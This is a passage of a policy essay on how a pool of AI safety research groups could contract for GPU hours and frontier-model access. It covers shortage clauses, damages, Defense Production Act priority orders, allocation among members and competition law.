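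If a developer replaces a model during a study, researchers can't finish the study on the new model. The contract should name the model version and require the developer to keep it available until the study ends. It should also require the developer to label any answer from a substitute model, such as the Claude Opus 4.8 answers that replaced some of Fable 5's, and not to count those tokens against the pool's quota.

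The contract should specify delivery dates just as precisely. It should measure the shortfall every quarter, because an annual total can hide late deliveries, as COVAX's did. Members may also want more compute hours before the big conference deadlines.

Given the AstraZeneca ruling, if the seller will accept only a best-efforts clause, the contract should name the data centres whose spare machines the seller must use.

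### One shortage under four contracts

Now suppose the market price rises to $6 an hour and the seller can fill only 60 percent of its orders. If the pool had bought $8 million in credits, it could order 1.33 million hours at the new price and would get 60 percent of them, or 800,000. It would have $3.2 million in credits left.

With a fixed volume and an equal cut for every customer, the pool would get 60 percent of 2 million hours, or 1.2 million, and a refund of $3.2 million. Damages of $2 for each of the 800,000 missing hours would add $1.6 million. The total of $4.8 million would be enough to replace the missing hours at $6 an hour.

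| Contract | Hours delivered | Left over | Total hours if the pool can buy more at $6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits | 800,000 | $3.2 million in credits | 1.33 million, all from the same seller |
| Fixed volume, equal cuts | 1.2 million | $3.2 million in cash | 1.73 million |
| Fixed volume, equal cuts, damages | 1.2 million | $4.8 million in cash | 2 million |
| Fixed volume, honoured priority | 2 million | nothing | 2 million |

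Let *B* be the budget, *p* the hourly price at signing, *m* the later hourly market price and *f* the fraction of orders the seller fills. Credits then yield *fB*/*m* hours, and a fixed-volume contract yields *fB*/*p* hours. To cover a replacement, damages must be *m* − *p* for each missing hour.

The last column assumes that replacement hours are available to buy. To replace 800,000 GPU-hours within three months, the pool would need about 365 GPUs running continuously. In a market like that of spring 2026, the pool probably couldn't buy that compute with the damages it received, and only priority would keep the experiments on schedule.

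If prices fall, a fixed-volume contract delivers less compute than the same money in credits would buy. At $3 an hour with no shortage, $8 million in credits would buy 2.67 million hours, while the fixed contract would still deliver 2 million.

### Priority and how to check it

A seller will probably charge for priority. Suppose the pool sees a 25 percent chance of a shortage like the one in the example, and could not use the refund to buy hours elsewhere. It would get 1.8 million hours on average without priority. With priority it would get everything it orders, so it could pay up to about $4.44 an hour and still average that many. If the chance of a shortage is 50 percent, it could pay up to $5. These are upper limits, because a refund is usually worth something.

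The seller may find the clause easy to accept because it takes few hours from other customers. Suppose the seller has promised 50 million hours in total, including 2 million to the pool, and can deliver only 30 million. If it serves the pool first, the other customers get 28 million of their 48 million hours, or 58 percent, instead of the 60 percent they would get if the shortfall were shared proportionally. A small pool should make this argument when it negotiates. The argument wouldn't work for a customer ordering 20 million hours, because serving that order first would leave the others with 33 percent.

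Priority is worth less if the seller promises it to many customers. If other customers with the same rank order 35 million hours, the seller can fill only 81 percent of the first-rank orders, and the pool gets about 1.6 million hours. The contract should therefore cap how many hours other customers can order at the pool's rank. The ranking should also cover the seller's own AI projects, because a company like SpaceX may want its GPUs back to train its own model.

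The pool can't tell whether the seller has kept to the ranking without knowing what other customers received. Their contracts are normally confidential, but an independent auditor could read them and report only the share of orders filled at each rank. If lower-ranked customers got 75 percent of what they ordered and the pool got 60 percent, the seller has broken its promise. The seller would need its other customers' consent to show their contracts to an auditor, so an audit clause is easiest to get from a young company that has signed few contracts.

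### Make-good hours and damages

If the seller owes only a refund, it has a reason to deliver less when the pool pays $4 an hour and the open market pays $6, because it earns $2 more for each hour it diverts. Damages of $2 an hour on top of the refund would cancel that gain, and damages of $2.50 would make delivery the better choice. The highest rebate in the EU's settlement with AstraZeneca was 40 percent. At that rate, the seller would owe $1.60 on a $4 hour and still gain 40 cents by diverting it.

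A fixed sum also falls short if the price keeps rising. At $8 an hour, the $4.8 million would replace only 600,000 of the missing hours. The draft term therefore ties damages to the market price, although the seller will want a cap. American and English courts may refuse to enforce a sum they consider a penalty, so the pool should record in advance what a delay would cost it, including the salaries of researchers who have to wait.

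The two sides must also agree on how to measure the market price. The published indexes differed so much in 2026 that the choice of index could decide whether the seller owed anything. Written quotes from three other providers would take longer to collect but would be closer to what the pool would pay.

The seller could supply the missing hours from another data centre or rent them from a competitor before it pays damages. The pool should be able to insist on cash instead if the replacement hours would come too late to be useful. A bank or other third party should hold any large prepayment until the seller delivers, in case the seller goes bankrupt.

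### Unused hours

If the pool has to pay for hours it can't use, it will want to resell them. In the example, it could sell 200,000 spare hours for $1.2 million, $400,000 more than it paid. The seller won't want a customer to compete with it, and donors may not want a charity to trade in GPU time. A compromise is to let the pool transfer spare hours at cost to other nonprofit researchers, similar to the EU's rule for surplus vaccine.

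Nonprofit researchers may have no use for the hours either, especially when GPUs are cheap everywhere, so the seller could also agree to take hours back at a discount, perhaps $3 each with a month's notice. A developer is very unlikely to allow resale of model access because it wants to know who is using the model, so unused tokens should carry over to the next year instead.

### Government suspensions

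Contracts commonly excuse a seller that can't deliver because of a war or natural disaster. *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), from the law firm Spencer Fane, advises companies to have these clauses also cover export controls and other government restrictions on AI, and to settle in advance what happens to fees and deadlines. The seller is usually not at fault, so the pool can't reasonably expect damages, but it shouldn't pay for access it doesn't get. If the pool had spent its $8 million on a year of Fable 5, it would have lost about $400,000 worth of access in the June 2026 interruption.

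A promise of advance notice would have helped little, since Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. But Spencer Fane also recommends that sellers state at signing that no government order is pending against the model, and tell customers promptly if that changes. Customers had no part in the negotiations over the controls, and the risk continued after June. When the commerce secretary withdrew the controls, he reserved the right to reimpose them "should circumstances change", without defining what that meant.

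The contract should also let the pool leave if a model comes back in a form the members can't study. Fable 5 returned with a stricter filter, which could ruin an experiment on how the model responds to dangerous requests. A second supplier helps only if the members have already tested their experiments on its model and their contract with the first supplier allows the switch.

Governments can interrupt a data centre's power too. Combs (2026) reports in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* that an October order allowed an electricity distributor to direct large customers to back-up power. A data centre with enough generators could keep running, so the clause should excuse the seller only for hours when the machines had to stop.

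### Priority-rated orders

The American government can also put its own orders ahead of the pool's. The Defense Production Act lets it attach a priority rating to an order for national defence. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019), a company must normally accept a rated order and fill it regardless of its other orders. The company can't charge the government more than it would for a comparable unrated order.

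The Defense Production Act covers services as well as goods, so it could apply to both GPU rental and model access. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein considers the government's power to have its orders filled first well established. His *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) explains that agencies regularly use this power to buy software and IT services, and that for a frontier model it would mean API access ahead of other customers.

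The Act also allows the president to make a company accept a contract and to allocate materials, services and facilities. eCFR's *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order* requires companies to comply with allocation orders, with some exceptions. These powers could in principle let the government decide how a cloud company divides all its GPUs. But presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, and courts have hardly tested it.

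A company can reject a rated order for a service it does not perform, or from a buyer that won't accept its regular terms, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. OpenAI could therefore resist a government order for o3's training checkpoints more easily than one for ordinary API access.

In February 2026, defence secretary Pete Hegseth threatened either to invoke the Act against Anthropic or to declare the company a "supply chain risk", according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). He wanted the military to have Claude without Anthropic's bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The dispute was over the terms of use, and nobody claimed that the military was waiting too long for compute.

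Rozenshtein thought the result would depend on what the government demanded. If it wanted the same model without the contractual limits, it could argue that the product had not changed, and the Act's broad language on allocation favoured the government. If it wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude, the demand would look much more like an order for a new product, and might also violate the company's freedom of speech.

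The government instead carried out its other threat. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation (Harris and Cho, 2026, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). One court later permanently blocked a key designation, while an appeals court upheld another.

The administration has also tried to influence access without issuing an order. In April it told Anthropic it opposed giving about 70 more companies access to Mythos Preview, partly because of concerns about compute, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). It added about 150 organisations in June. A contract can't do much about such pressure, because a developer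 may give in without an order that would trigger the suspension clause.

No priority-rated order for a frontier model or rented GPUs is publicly known from 2026, though some defence computing contracts may well have carried ratings. The administration used the Defense Production Act more openly for energy. Federation of American Scientists' *Trump’s DPA Play* describes a March order that gave the Energy Department allocation powers, and The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* (2026) reported in October that Trump had made financial incentives possible for oil projects.

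A rated order would take priority over the pool's order even if the contract ranked the pool first. If the seller can deliver 30 million hours and the government takes 29 million, the pool gets at most 1 million of its 2 million. The Act also protects companies from damages claims over failures that result from complying with it. The contract should still entitle the pool to a refund and to first claim on any remaining capacity.

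A pool can't put a priority rating on its own order. It might benefit from one if an agency hired it to do testing, since contractors can pass a rating on to their suppliers. But the testing would have to serve national defence, and members might lose some freedom to publish the work.

Most of the Act's powers expire on 11 December 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the date from 30 September, in a stopgap law that the president signed on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). If the Act lapses, agencies can't issue new rated contracts. During an earlier lapse, Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act lapse effects on rated contracts and orders* argued that agencies could still place rated orders under existing contracts.

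Congress may also narrow the Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would extend the Act to 2031 but allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April. The change might not restrict a president much, because presidents often declare national emergencies.

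The government would have less need to move ahead of other buyers if it had more compute of its own. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, urged Congress in May to secure a dedicated supply of compute for national security and compared it to the country's petroleum reserve. OpenAI would benefit, since the government would use the machines to run frontier models. The purchase would also take chips from other buyers unless manufacturers produced more.

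### Rules inside the pool

The pool also has to divide its hours among its members. It should publish its admission rules before it collects any money, so that members know whom they are sharing with. For GPUs, the main questions are whether the project is safety research and whether the group can use the hours on time. For model access, the group's security matters too, because one stolen key could cause every member to lose access.

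The Center for AI Safety also checks projects after admission. It can suspend anyone who uses its cluster for unapproved work, and when a group asks for more time, the center's staff consider both the new proposal and what the group has already produced. Judging past results discourages waste, but it also favours projects that are likely to succeed over riskier ones.

Suppose ten groups each expect 200,000 hours, but the pool receives only 1.2 million. If the pool cuts every share equally, each group gets 120,000 hours, enough for six of Tice and colleagues' runs instead of ten. Equal cuts are quick to apply and hard to dispute. They work well for groups that can do part of an experiment, but a group that has to compare ten models may learn little from six.

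Reviewers could instead choose six groups to receive their full 200,000 hours. This suits experiments that are worthless when incomplete, but it leaves four groups with nothing. It is also slow, since NAIRR applicants can wait three months for a decision. A pool can save time by ranking projects before the year begins and using the ranking only if hours run short.

An internal auction would let members show how urgently they need compute. The pool could give each group 100 points a quarter to bid for blocks of hours. If members bid with real money instead, the richest groups would win. A group that must test a model before its release might bid 90 points for a block, while another waits for a quiet week and bids 10 for a block of the same size. Feeding America has long used a similar system, in which its member food banks bid for donated food with an internal currency. An auction might not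 work with only ten bidders, because they could easily agree not to compete.

None of these methods is quick enough when someone discovers dangerous behaviour in a new model. The pool could keep 10 percent of its hours for emergencies and let two or three people assign them within a day. It should set these hours aside before it divides the rest, since COVAX's reserve for refugees fell far short of its target. If no emergency occurs, the pool can release the hours a month before the quarter ends.

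Nobody has compared these systems for safety research, so my preference for a small pool is hard to justify from evidence. Equal cuts with a minimum useful share are probably a sensible starting point. Groups that can't use a reduced share could trade it for a full share the next quarter.

The contract should set a deadline for returning unused hours, to discourage members from requesting too many. A member that returns hours 30 days ahead might keep half their value as credit for the next quarter, while one that lets them lapse would get no credit. Members that want the right to withdraw should pay for it, and the pool should never sign a take-or-pay contract based on their orders.

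Most members will also get compute elsewhere. A ban on deals outside the pool would drive away the largest groups, but the pool should ask members what other compute they have so it can judge need. If members buy directly from the pool's own supplier, those orders should count towards the pool's volume discount. Otherwise the supplier can weaken the pool by offering its largest members slightly better terms.

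### Developers as funders

OpenAI and Anthropic already give money to funds for outside safety research, and a pool may need their help to reach a useful size. If a developer provides $5 million of the $8 million, it can threaten to withhold 62.5 percent of next year's budget without mentioning any particular study. Paying several years in advance and capping any one developer's share both reduce this pressure.

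A developer should have no vote on who gets compute hours and no access to proposals that concern its own models. Pool staff who have worked for the developer or own its shares should recuse themselves from those decisions. The pool should name its funders and, with the applicants' consent, publish the projects it rejects, so that outsiders can look for patterns in the rejections.

Funders and suppliers also need separate promises about publication. The supplier could have 30 business days to identify security problems or trade secrets, the longest delay the EU's Code of Practice normally allows. After that, the researchers could publish even if the supplier disagreed with them. The supplier should not be able to end the contract, lower a rate limit or refuse a renewal because of what the researchers found, though the reason for refusing a renewal will always be hard to prove.

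The Center for AI Safety asks its users to acknowledge its support and state that their conclusions are their own. Such a disclaimer mainly protects the sponsor from blame and would not help researchers if the sponsor disliked their results.

### Competition law

Competition authorities worry about buyers who join together to force prices down. The EU distinguishes joint purchasing, which is often legal, from buyer cartels, which it treats as inherently harmful. Lexgo's *Horizontal Guidelines 2023* explains that cartel members coordinate what each will pay or how each will negotiate, but don't negotiate jointly with the supplier. Buyers can also form a cartel by exchanging commercially sensitive information outside a genuine joint purchase.

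Van Bael & Bellis (2023) distinguish joint purchasing from a buyers' cartel by whether the buyers negotiate openly and collectively under a clear agreement. This makes side deals the riskiest part of a compute pool. If ten groups agree to pay no more than $4 an hour but then negotiate separately, they may have formed a cartel, as CMS's *The new EU rules on horizontal cooperation agreements* explains. Members should therefore report their other contracts only to the pool's staff, who should not pass on the prices.

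Genuine joint buying can still break EU law if it restricts competition. The Commission considers this unlikely when the members together have no more than 15 percent of both the market where they buy and the market where they sell. Crowell & Moring's *Getting Ready For a Group Discount* calls this a "soft safe harbor" because it indicates low risk but is not an exemption. Britain uses the same threshold. According to Linklaters' *UK buying groups get some pointers in the new Horizontal Guidance*, a buying group there is also safer if it has a written agreement, negotiates through a common organisation and tells suppliers in advance that it acts for its members.

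As a buyer, the pool is far below the 15 percent limit. Even in a market of only 100,000 GPUs, 2 million GPU-hours would be about 0.2 percent of a year's supply. But few organisations sell independent tests of frontier models, so a pool of evaluators could easily have more than 15 percent of that market. Exceeding the limit would not make the pool illegal, but its lawyers would have to assess its actual effects on competition.

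American courts also usually weigh the benefits of joint buying against its harms, but they treat a bare agreement among buyers to hold down prices as illegal in itself. In a 1985 case about a stationery cooperative, the Supreme Court recognised that joint buying can make markets more competitive. Federal agencies used to tell healthcare providers that joint purchases were normally safe if they made up less than 35 percent of a product's sales and cost less than 20 percent of each competing member's revenue. They withdrew that guidance in 2023.

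Many safety groups would fail the old 20 percent test, because compute can be their largest expense after salaries. The test addressed the risk that competitors with nearly identical costs could more easily fix the prices they charge. This risk matters little for university groups that publish their work for free, but more for evaluators that bid for the same customers.

A joint refusal to deal is legally riskier than a joint purchase. If evaluators agreed not to test a developer's next model until the developer gave them all better access, a court might treat this as a boycott, even though their aim was safer AI. The members could more safely negotiate together and leave each member free to accept or reject the terms.
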